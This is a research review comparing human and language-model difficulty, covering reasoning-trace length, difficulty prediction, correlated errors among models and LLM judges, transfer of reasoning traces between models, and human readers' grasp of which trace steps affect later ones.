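Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people and models react to hard problems in the same way. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), Wang reanalysed data from de Varda's study and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer traces when they failed.

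Some people apparently gave up early. The fastest quarter of people's wrong answers had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models that failed tended to keep writing, and their traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length.

The result is weaker for other kinds of problem. On everyday cause and effect, the pattern was similar but less certain for people. On puzzles about relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, and the difference appeared only in a joint analysis. The data contain just one attempt by each model at each problem, so the comparison is between models that succeeded and models that failed, not between repeated attempts by the same model.

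Trace length isn't a simple measure of difficulty for models either. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, OpenAI's models generally used more tokens on problems they failed more often. But the number of tokens varied widely on problems they almost never solved.

### Predicting what students find hard

A model could have difficulty with the same questions as people without being able to estimate how hard people find them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this ability directly. They gave models exam questions with the correct answers, asked how difficult each question was, and compared the estimates with real students' results. More than 300 students had answered each medical question.

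The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty, where 1 means the model put the questions in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average of 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
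| SAT math | 1,385 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average | | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Being better at the exam didn't make a model better at predicting which questions students would miss. On SAT math, GPT-5's predictions were worse than those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model that scored 0.40. The advanced models tended to rate questions as too easy and to give many of them similar ratings. Asking a model to imagine a weak, an average and a strong student and then averaging its estimates helped somewhat, raising GPT-5's overall score from 0.34 to 0.47.

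The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the student results, which Li and colleagues call a "machine consensus". This suggests that the models have a common way of judging difficulty that doesn't match students' experience, but the comparison is between different kinds of data. The models all estimated difficulty from the same text and instructions, whereas the student results record exam performance. Experienced teachers' estimates might also be closer to each other than to the results. To find out, researchers would need to collect teachers' estimates and measure agreement among teachers, among models, and between the two groups.

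Li and colleagues also measured which questions the models themselves found hard. They treated the models as if they were students taking the exam and fitted a Rasch model, a standard statistical model in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is 2 units higher, it is 88%. The difficulties estimated from the models' own answers matched the student data even less well than the models' predictions did. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for models.

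This seems to conflict with Arthur's finding that people and models failed on the same stories. One likely reason is that the exams test knowledge as well as reasoning, while the stories require only everyday knowledge. A medical student may not have learned about a rare disease that nearly every large model has read about. Another reason is that when almost every model gets a question right, the few remaining errors give a poor estimate of how hard it is compared with other easy questions. A low correlation on these exams is therefore good evidence that models and students differ in what they know, but weaker evidence that they differ in how they reason.

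### Marking short answers

Answers that are hard for people to mark aren't reliably hard for models to mark. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to the same ten questions. The outcome was the models' agreement with human scores, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Hardy used the agreement between human markers to measure how hard each question was for people to mark.

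There was no detectable relationship between how hard a question was for people to mark and how well models marked it. Some of the easiest questions for people to mark were among the hardest for models. But the analysis covered only ten questions, too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship. It also combined many kinds of language model, from small ones trained for a single question to general chatbots.

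Hardy suggests one reason a model might struggle where a teacher doesn't. Children often spell words as they sound, and a teacher can usually tell what they mean. A model divides text into tokens, and a misspelled word may break into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data.

### Effort, prediction and marking

These studies can all be right, because they measure different things. The length of a reasoning trace shows how much a model wrote while solving a problem. A difficulty estimate is a model's prediction of how hard people will find a problem, and a marking score shows how closely a model applies somebody else's standard.

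Suppose an exam question depends on a rare drug interaction. Students and a model might both take longer on it than on most questions, but the model might get it right while most students get it wrong. The model might also predict that students will find the question easy. Examiners might have no trouble marking students' explanations, while the model misreads some of the handwriting or spelling. Only the time taken, a measure of effort, would suggest that the question is hard in the same way for students and the model.

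Someone writing a text such as a long proof who wants to know where readers will slow down could look at where a model writes more. Asking the model which passages students will fail to understand is a different test, and Li and colleagues' results suggest its answers would be only a rough guide.

### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

There is extensive evidence on shared errors between models. CAPA is Goel and colleagues' measure of matching answers. In its full form, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the results, which gives the chance that two answers drawn at random, one from each model, would be the same.

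Suppose two models each give a probability of 0.3 to the right answer, 0.6 to one wrong answer and 0.05 to each of the other two. If both give 0.6 to the same wrong answer, the sum is 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 0.46. If they give it to different wrong answers, the sum is about 0.15. CAPA averages these sums over all the questions, then corrects the average for chance as kappa does.

The rise in CAPA as models become more capable has practical drawbacks. For instance, when Goel and colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, the strong model improved less if the two had been making similar mistakes.

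Part of the rise may come from the questions themselves. Strong models answer most of the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors cluster on questions that are very hard, badly worded or wrongly marked in the answer key. This clustering raises CAPA as well as kappa, even if two models work in different ways.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. For 71 models on a set of questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

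Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But accurate models' errors were more alike even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a very weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers. If one option in a physics question results from forgetting to square a number, two students who get the question wrong will probably both choose that option, so they too would match far more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues' results show that models share many wrong answers, but researchers would need the same figure for pairs of people to show that models share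 more than people do.

The order of the options can also make models look more alike. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions and found that part of a model's apparent confidence came from an option's position in the list. Two models that both lean towards the first option will sometimes make the same mistake just because of that bias. In an exploratory check, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than Ding's chance baseline predicted, but only at the two smaller of the three model sizes. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models always share more errors.

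Ding's main experiment also shows that a model can repeat its mistakes consistently. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases tested, and in nearly half of those cases its usual answer was wrong. A second opinion from the same model is therefore often of little use. A different company's model should be more useful, but how much more depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

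### Shared errors among the strongest judges

Some of the newest evidence on this overlap comes from models acting as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. The strongest judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs.

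The correlation between two of these judges' errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For example, two judges who are each wrong on 8% of the 400 pairs would both be wrong on about 19 pairs with a correlation of 0.56, compared with two or three if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues also calculated how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

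| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The errors of strong and weak judges were largely unrelated, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. Models therefore don't all find the same things hard. A strong model may share many difficulties with other strong models but few with a weak one.

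The researchers checked whether the frontier judges simply got the hardest pairs wrong. They adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight judges, and the average correlation between frontier judges stayed at about 0.47. This may be a weak test, because the two groups' errors barely overlap, so the open-weight judges' mistakes are a poor guide to which pairs are hard for frontier judges.

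At this level of accuracy, mistakes in the reference answers could also make strong judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and that two strong judges are each truly wrong 5% of the time, independently. When both judges correctly reject a bad reference answer, the test counts this as a shared error. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are unrelated. A weak judge who is truly wrong 34% of the time would show a correlation of only about 0.07 with either strong judge, which happens to equal the figure in the experiment. This calculation doesn't show that any reference answers are wrong, but it is a reason for researchers to have people recheck the pairs that all the strong judges miss.

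On a second dataset, about safety, the same three judges matched the reference answers only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Safety judgments depend partly on the standard applied, so the models may share a standard that differs from the one behind the reference answers. If so, their shared errors wouldn't show that they make the same mistakes in reasoning.

### Forecasting errors

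Forecasting is the only case where a study gives figures for both people and models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models' errors are roughly three to five times as strongly correlated.

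Spiro takes the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on combining the judgments of a crowd. The forecasters in that paper were different people answering different questions, which may have been easier or harder than these and may have had other kinds of answer.

The way Spiro calculates errors also makes a high correlation likely. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors on a question therefore subtract the same outcome.

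Suppose half the events happen, and two people who haven't read the questions each pick a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. Both errors will be negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't, so the correlation between their errors would be about 0.95. By this measure, two people guessing at random would look more alike than GPT-4o and Claude, whose correlation is 0.77. We therefore can't conclude much from the 0.77 until somebody calculates the same figure for individual people on the same questions.

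It would be better to look separately at events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group, every event has the same outcome, so any remaining correlation has to come from the forecasts. That correlation could still reflect information that any sensible forecaster would use, which is another reason to compare it with the correlation between people's forecasts.

Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of Metaculus forecasters. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, models and forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of an event on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. But the comparison used only five topics. On 60 later questions the correlation was −0.28, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. Spiro suggests that models learned their biases from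 the same sources as people. If so, models might resemble each other so closely partly because each resembles people.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair experiment would give the same questions to several models and several people, with the same information and the same way of answering. It would then calculate the same statistic for three kinds of pair: two models, two people, and one of each. Forecasts would need to come from the same date, before anyone knew the outcomes. Spiro's models made their forecasts in 2025 about events that went back as far as 2019, and Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose answers they had probably seen in training. (Removing these questions left the correlation between models almost unchanged.)

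The experiment would also have to compare individuals with individuals, because group averages correlate much more strongly than individuals do. If the errors of any two people correlate at 0.2, the average errors of two separate groups of 30 will correlate at about 0.88. Arthur's figure of 0.67 compares the average of eight models with the averages of groups of about 30 people, so it can't be compared with a figure for pairs of individuals, such as 0.1 to 0.3. It also doesn't mean that any one model resembles any one person that closely.

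People are also less consistent than a model set to answer with little randomness. Two people may disagree because one lost concentration, which lowers the correlation between people for reasons unrelated to what they find hard. Asking each person some of the questions twice would show how much of the difference is noise. Models should also answer several times, with their usual randomness.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, so ten models from two companies should not be treated as ten independent examples. A comparison should use people and models with similar overall scores, and questions hard enough that both make plenty of mistakes. Experts should first check the official answers, especially on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

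The three correlations would then be fairly easy to interpret. If a model's difficulties match a person's about as closely as two people's match each other, the model's difficulties are within the normal human range. This could be true even if models resemble each other more than people do, because models might all be close to the human average while people vary around it. If the correlation between a model and a person is well below both the correlation between two models and the correlation between two people, models have difficulties of their own.

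The closest existing results, from everyday stories and visual puzzles, suggest different answers. On most groups of stories, the model that best matched people predicted a person's answers about as well as other people's answers did. On the ARC puzzles, models' success rates were much more similar to each other's than to people's. Those puzzles aren't multiple-choice, so tempting wrong options can't explain why the models agreed. Models may share difficulties that people don't have, although the ARC comparison involved only two families of model.

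## Can one model follow another model's reasoning?

A model often does much better on a problem after reading enough of another model's reasoning trace than it would alone. However, it may simply have found the answer in the trace. Reading only the opening of a trace also helps far less on problems well beyond the reading model's ability.

### Measuring how much a trace helps

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by giving weaker models longer and longer openings of the same traces. Twelve models with public weights wrote 84,396 traces on three sets of questions: 5,000 competition problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, then read the traces that ended in the right answer.

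The researchers cut each trace after every third sentence. They gave the reader the problem and each opening, formatted as if the reader had written it, and let the reader write up to 1,024 more tokens. If the reader still gave no answer, they added the words "The answer is" and let it finish. The readers made about 6.4 million attempts.

The researchers then grouped the cuts by how far through the trace they came, in steps of 2%, and calculated two scores. The first is first-order transfer utility, which is the reader's average accuracy over all n steps:

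first-order score = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ) / n

Here μᵢ is the share of traces from which the reader gets the right answer at step i. If there are four equally spaced cuts and the reader is right on 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the traces, the score is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.55.

A second reader that was right on the same 55% of items at every cut would also score 0.55, although the later parts of the traces hadn't helped it at all. Second-order transfer utility separates these cases. It uses the first cut at which the reader gets each item right, and ignores items that the reader never gets right. If hᵢ is the share of first successes that come at step i, then:

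second-order score = −(h₁ log h₁ + h₂ log h₂ + … + hₙ log hₙ) / log n

The second-order score is the entropy of the first successes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 1 if they are spread evenly through the trace and 0 if they all come at the same point. If the first reader keeps every right answer it finds, its first successes are split 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, which gives a score of 0.96. The second reader scores 0. In the real data, the score had a correlation of −0.91 with trace length, so it mostly measures how short a trace is.

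### Are more accurate models harder to follow?

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate writer, getting 81% of the questions right on average, but it was one of the least helpful, ranking 11th of 12 on first-order transfer utility. The table shows seven of the writers. Accuracy and rank cover all three datasets, and the other columns cover MATH only.

| Writer | Accuracy | Transfer rank | Tokens per trace | First-order score | Score without leaked answers |
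|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 581 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 2,164 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3,456 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 684 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 4,471 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 1,311 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 593 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Across the 36 combinations of writer and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and first-order score was −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but that weaker ones learn little from.

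But part of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. The writers were most accurate on MATH, where readers can't easily guess the answer, and least accurate on GPQA, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Ranking the 12 writers within each dataset, using the published scores, gives correlations of only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With so few writers, none of these is clearly different from zero. The safer conclusion is that accurate writers aren't reliably more helpful to weak readers. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first on transfer and joint third on accuracy, so a writer can do well at both.

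The experiment probably understates some writers' accuracy too. QwQ-32B solved only 40% of the MATH problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured 98% for the same model on a selection of 500 MATH problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. If QwQ reached the token limit on the harder problems, its successful traces would come mainly from easier ones, which would raise its transfer score. Roytburg and colleagues say in their main text that they used only problems all the large models solved, which would prevent this, but in their appendix they say they used every trace that reached the correct answer.

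### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces helped readers more. The correlation between length and first-order score was 0.68 overall and 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA. Because the researchers cut traces by percentage, a reader that sees 20% of an average MATH trace gets nearly 900 tokens from OpenReasoning-32B but only about 116 from GPT-OSS-120B.

To control for this, they estimated how much of each writer's score could be predicted from its trace length, subtracted that, and ranked the writers again. Across all the datasets, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one. The correlation was only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, which is too low to be reliable with 12 writers. The ranking on these two datasets may therefore depend mostly on length. It would still be informative, because a long trace may help by including steps that a short one skips.

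In a typical trace, the right answer first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through, so readers usually had no answer to copy until near the end. When the researchers counted only openings in which they hadn't detected the answer, the ranking of writers stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. But Kimi-K2-Thinking dropped from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its apparent helpfulness came from stating answers early. GPT-OSS-120B fell to last place on both. These figures are approximate because the detector for MATH missed about a quarter of the stated answers in a hand-labelled sample.

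### What does the reader take from the text?

A better way to separate copying from reasoning is to control what the reader may do after the cut. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the reader either answer immediately, using only the opening and what it already knew, or continue reasoning first.

The experiment used three models as writers and four weaker models as readers, and divided each writer's reasoning trace into ten parts. The questions came from AIME, a US mathematics competition with whole-number answers; MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam; and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. When readers had the whole trace, their accuracy was within half a percentage point of the writer's on AIME and MMLU-Pro, and within four points on ZebraLogic. Without a trace, the smallest reader solved only 16% of the AIME problems,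 while the writers solved 70% to 84%. But a complete trace usually states the answer, so readers may only have needed to copy it to match the writer.

On AIME, readers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the trace. In 94.5% of cases, a reader's first right answer came only when the opening of the trace already contained it. The four readers also improved at almost the same rate as they saw more of the trace, although their own success rates ranged from 16% to 46%.

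When the same readers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared. They could probably have solved some of these problems anyway. Each reader also had several chances to succeed, one at each cut, although the researchers reduced the role of luck by taking the most common answer from several attempts.

For this reason, the most useful evidence comes from 494 openings that didn't contain the answer, on problems that the reader couldn't solve without help. Cheng and colleagues had a model classify the help each opening gave. It labeled 235 as giving an approach, such as a useful equation or a way of splitting the problem into cases, and 234 as giving concrete progress, such as a partial calculation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with the model's label in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. A reader can therefore build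 on another model's unfinished argument, and sometimes needs only the idea behind it.

On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, readers reached their first right answer before the trace stated it in 64% of cases, even when they had to answer immediately. They differed in accuracy before seeing any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as they saw more. Much of their success probably came from their own knowledge, so the trace may have added nothing for many questions.

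The answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a grid, and its squares can appear in a trace one at a time. On average, readers that had to answer immediately first got the whole grid right after 83% of its squares had appeared. Readers that could continue reasoning needed only 38%, because they could work out the rest from the squares already filled in.

The small reader models that Roytburg and colleagues used could also continue the reasoning, but only for 1,024 tokens. A model could therefore get a high transfer score because the reasoning stated the answer, the reasoning gave the model a useful start, or the model could already answer the question.

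### Help on problems that the reader can't solve

Li and Goyal tested openings on problems that were much harder for the reader. For each of ten open-weight models, they chose problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then gave the model the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a successful trace from one of three stronger models and let it continue.

On math problems that all ten models found this hard, no model solved more than 9.2% with help. On their own lists of hard problems, the models solved between 20% and 35%, with an average of 27%. But 19% of the openings already contained the right answer, and models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one.

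When the researchers gave the models openings for problems the models could reliably solve alone, at least 98% of their answers were right, so the unfamiliar style of the openings doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

The models did better with help on programming tasks, where success on the shared set of hard problems ranged from 21% to 47%. But most models did at least as well when they had to answer immediately after a long opening as when they could keep reasoning. The opening usually contained enough for them to answer, and further reasoning sometimes led them away from the right answer.

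These results seem less encouraging than those of Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies selected their cases differently. Cheng and colleagues looked at openings that had led to a success and asked what was useful in them. Li and Goyal started with problems that the reader almost always failed and counted how often help was enough for it to succeed. Another model's trace may be most useful for problems slightly beyond the reader's ability. To follow a much harder argument, the reader still has to complete the remaining steps, which may be as difficult as the ones it has been given.

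### Recovering from misleading text

A good reader should also notice when a text goes wrong. Li and Goyal tested this in 15 open-weight models, using 200 math questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They took the beginning of a model's own correct trace, added the words "Wait. Let me think", and inserted part of the model's reasoning about a different question. The model then had to return to the original question and answer it.

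The models recovered 75% of the time on average, but they varied enormously. The table shows five of them.

| Reader | Average score on math tests | Recovered | Recovered when the distraction came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60% | 98% | 97% |
| LIMO-32B | 67% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 72% | 33% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 83% | 33% | 17% |

AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 models at solving math problems alone but the second worst at recovering. Li and Goyal conclude that stronger models are often more fragile. Across all 15 models, however, the rank correlation between math ability and recovery in the published scores is only about −0.2. Math ability is therefore a poor guide to recovery, but stronger models don't show a clear trend of doing worse.

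Distractions were hardest to recover from at the start of a trace, before the model had restated the question. When the researchers kept the model's original first paragraph, which usually restates the question, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate after an early distraction rose from 21% to 75%. The restatement adds no information, since the question is already in the prompt, but it may help keep the model on the problem.

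This test differs from finding a mistake in a proof because the inserted text may be good reasoning about another problem. The model only has to detect that the subject has changed. A person would probably notice this quickly, although Li and Goyal didn't test any people. The models may fail because they tend to continue whatever they seem to have been writing. The results were similar when the researchers inserted reasoning by other models instead.

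The tendency depends partly on training. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The models trained on AM-Thinking's traces did about as well on math tests as the others, but recovered less often. They seem to have picked up the weakness from the style of those traces, since there were no wrong answers to copy. Further training by trial and error, with rewards for right answers, raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 percentage points. Li and Goyal suggest that this kind of training, unlike copying correct traces, exposes a model to its own failed attempts.

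### Do models read their own family more easily?

Models from the same developer often share a design and training data, so they might find each other's reasoning easier to continue. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA. A larger model from each family wrote solutions to 5,000 MATH problems, and a smaller model from each family continued them.

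They cut the solutions at the points where the writer had passed 25%, 50% and 75% of its total uncertainty, measured from the probabilities it gave the tokens it wrote. The table shows how often each reader reached the right answer.

| Writer | Reader | Reader alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36% | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48% | 44% | 53% | 64% |
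| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48% | 42% | 46% | 50% |

Lu and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that handovers work better within a model family. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the better of the two readers when working alone, beat Gemma-3-1B on both writers' solutions at every cutoff point. It also did better with the Gemma writer's solutions than with those of the larger LLaMA model.

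A fairer check is to compare LLaMA-3.1-8B's lead over Gemma-3-1B on the two writers' text. At the first two cuts, the lead was about four percentage points smaller on Gemma's text, which suggests a small family advantage. At the last cut, it was about the same on both.

The table also shows that LLaMA-3.1-8B did worse when given the first part of either writer's solution than when given no help. One possible reason is that the opening commits the model to a method it wouldn't otherwise have used and can't complete.

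Roytburg and colleagues found a modest family effect as well. When they replaced Phi-3-Mini with the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, the four writers built on Qwen models rose in the ranking by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT. Family seems to matter, but in these experiments usually less than which model wrote the text and how capable the reader is.

### Does the same explanation lead to the same answer?

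An explanation might also lead several readers to the same conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, using five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each model's own trace with another model's, after a separate model had removed any sentences that stated the answer. They then measured how often two models gave the same answer.

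On 100 medical calculation questions, sharing a trace raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. On 100 questions that asked models to work out the rule behind some examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Accuracy on the medical questions rose much less, from 29% with no reasoning to about 40% with the best shared traces. At 40% accuracy, two models can both be right on at most 40% of the questions on average. Since they agreed on 66%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least a quarter of the questions.

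Even capable models followed poor explanations. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the medical questions correctly with no reasoning, but only 24% with a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 10% to 34% with a trace from QwQ-32B. The traces clearly influenced both models' answers.

Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood an argument. Cheng and colleagues found something similar on AIME. When four readers had to answer immediately, a third of their first unanimous answers came before the trace had stated the right answer, and many of these early agreements were unstable. The share fell to 8% when the readers had to agree at two successive cuts.

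Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood. The four kinds of trace came from GPT-OSS-20B, DAPO-Qwen-32B and two combinations of several models. In the combined traces, two models proposed each short piece of text and a third selected the one that was least surprising given its own predictions.

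The participants preferred the kinds of trace that produced more agreement between models. This is weak evidence that people and models find the same explanations easy to follow, because it comes from only four kinds of trace, and two unrelated rankings of four things will match exactly one time in 24. The participants also judged the explanations without having to use them, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations.

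Participants' clarity ratings matched models' accuracy less well. Other models averaged 39% on the medical questions with traces from GPT-OSS-20B and 38% with traces from DAPO-Qwen-32B, but participants rated the GPT-OSS traces more than a point lower for clarity on a five-point scale. A trace can apparently contain what a model needs to answer a question and still seem unclear to a person.

### Does a right answer show that the reader understood?

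None of these scores directly measures understanding. A reader can reach the right answer by copying, guessing or solving the problem in its own way, and it can follow an argument well but get the last calculation wrong. Asking readers to check a trace is a more direct test, which Roytburg and colleagues also tried. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant an error in correct traces and carry it through to a wrong answer, then asked small models whether each trace was fully correct.

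Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the MATH problems alone, but when it checked reasoning traces, its average accuracy across faulty and correct ones was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Like a person, a model can sometimes check reasoning that it couldn't have produced. Phi-3-Mini scored only 57% on the science questions in GPQA, perhaps because checking them requires facts that it didn't know and couldn't work out from the trace. Llama-3.2-1B did no better than chance at checking MATH traces.

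On MATH, traces with higher transfer utility were also easier to check. The correlation between a writer's first-order score and Phi-3-Mini's precision (the share of the traces it rejected that were wrong) was 0.90. After controlling for length, the correlation was still 0.84 on MATH, but it disappeared on GPQA. So in mathematics, transfer utility seems to capture something that matters for checking as well as for finishing an answer. But the checkers only had to say yes or no, so they may have rejected some traces without finding the faulty step.

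Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The researchers repeated the test with traces that had gone wrong naturally, on problems that most of the writers failed. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of faulty traces caught. The score of Phi-3-Mini, a weak checker, fell only from 0.90 to 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate writer, it fell from 0.83 to 0.47, and Phi-3-Mini missed many of the real mistakes.

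There is no comparable evidence for the full traces of leading closed models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the traces. A summary might be much easier to follow than the full trace, or it might omit steps the reader needs. The models in all five studies date from 2024 or 2025, and today's models may write and read quite differently.

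The weakest readers were small even for their time, but their size doesn't seem to explain which traces helped them. On a sample of 151 MATH problems, the ranking of the 12 writers was almost the same with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B as the reader as with Phi-3-Mini, with a correlation of 0.92. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the correlation was 0.74. Qwen3-4B scored between 0.83 and 0.98 whichever model had written the trace, so the differences between writers were fairly small for a capable reader, at least on problems it could often solve alone. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and warn that what is legible to a weak model may differ from what is legible to a person.

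## Can people follow a model's reasoning?

People can usually understand the individual sentences in a reasoning trace, at least when the problem is easy. They are much worse at telling which sentences affected what the model wrote next, and reading a trace helps them only modestly in judging whether the answer is right. Some traces also contain strange wording that nobody has managed to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether it helps the model.

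### Which steps affect later steps?

The most direct test with human readers is *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school math problems, deleted one sentence from a trace, and had the model regenerate a later sentence (the target) without it. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the deletion could change the result. Another model then rated the new sentence's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the two were very different, the deleted sentence had a causal effect on the target.

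Each question showed a trace up to the target and offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had a causal effect on the target. As a hint, readers also saw how the target would begin if the causal sentence were missing. Eighty people answered 50 questions each and took 52 seconds per question on average. They chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

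The readers weren't choosing at random, since at least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the questions. But that option was right on only 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 25.) People's accuracy was 21% on Qwen's traces, which is worse than chance, and 38% on DeepSeek-R1's. People seem to have understood the traces in similar ways, but their understanding often didn't match what had affected the model.

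How worrying this is depends on what the questions measure. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 20 by four. People most often chose an earlier sentence that gave the "four times" relationship. But the trace repeats that relationship just before the target, so deleting the first mention made little difference. A careful reader could have worked out that the right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep".

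In a very different question, the model had correctly calculated that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The sentence with a causal effect was "Okay, let's see", at the very start of the trace. Without it, the model went straight to its conclusion. Nobody could discover this by following the argument. Because the model always chose its most probable token, even a tiny change in the probabilities could lead it to write something different. The low scores therefore show that people can't predict how a model will react to small changes in its text, but people may still be able to follow the arithmetic.

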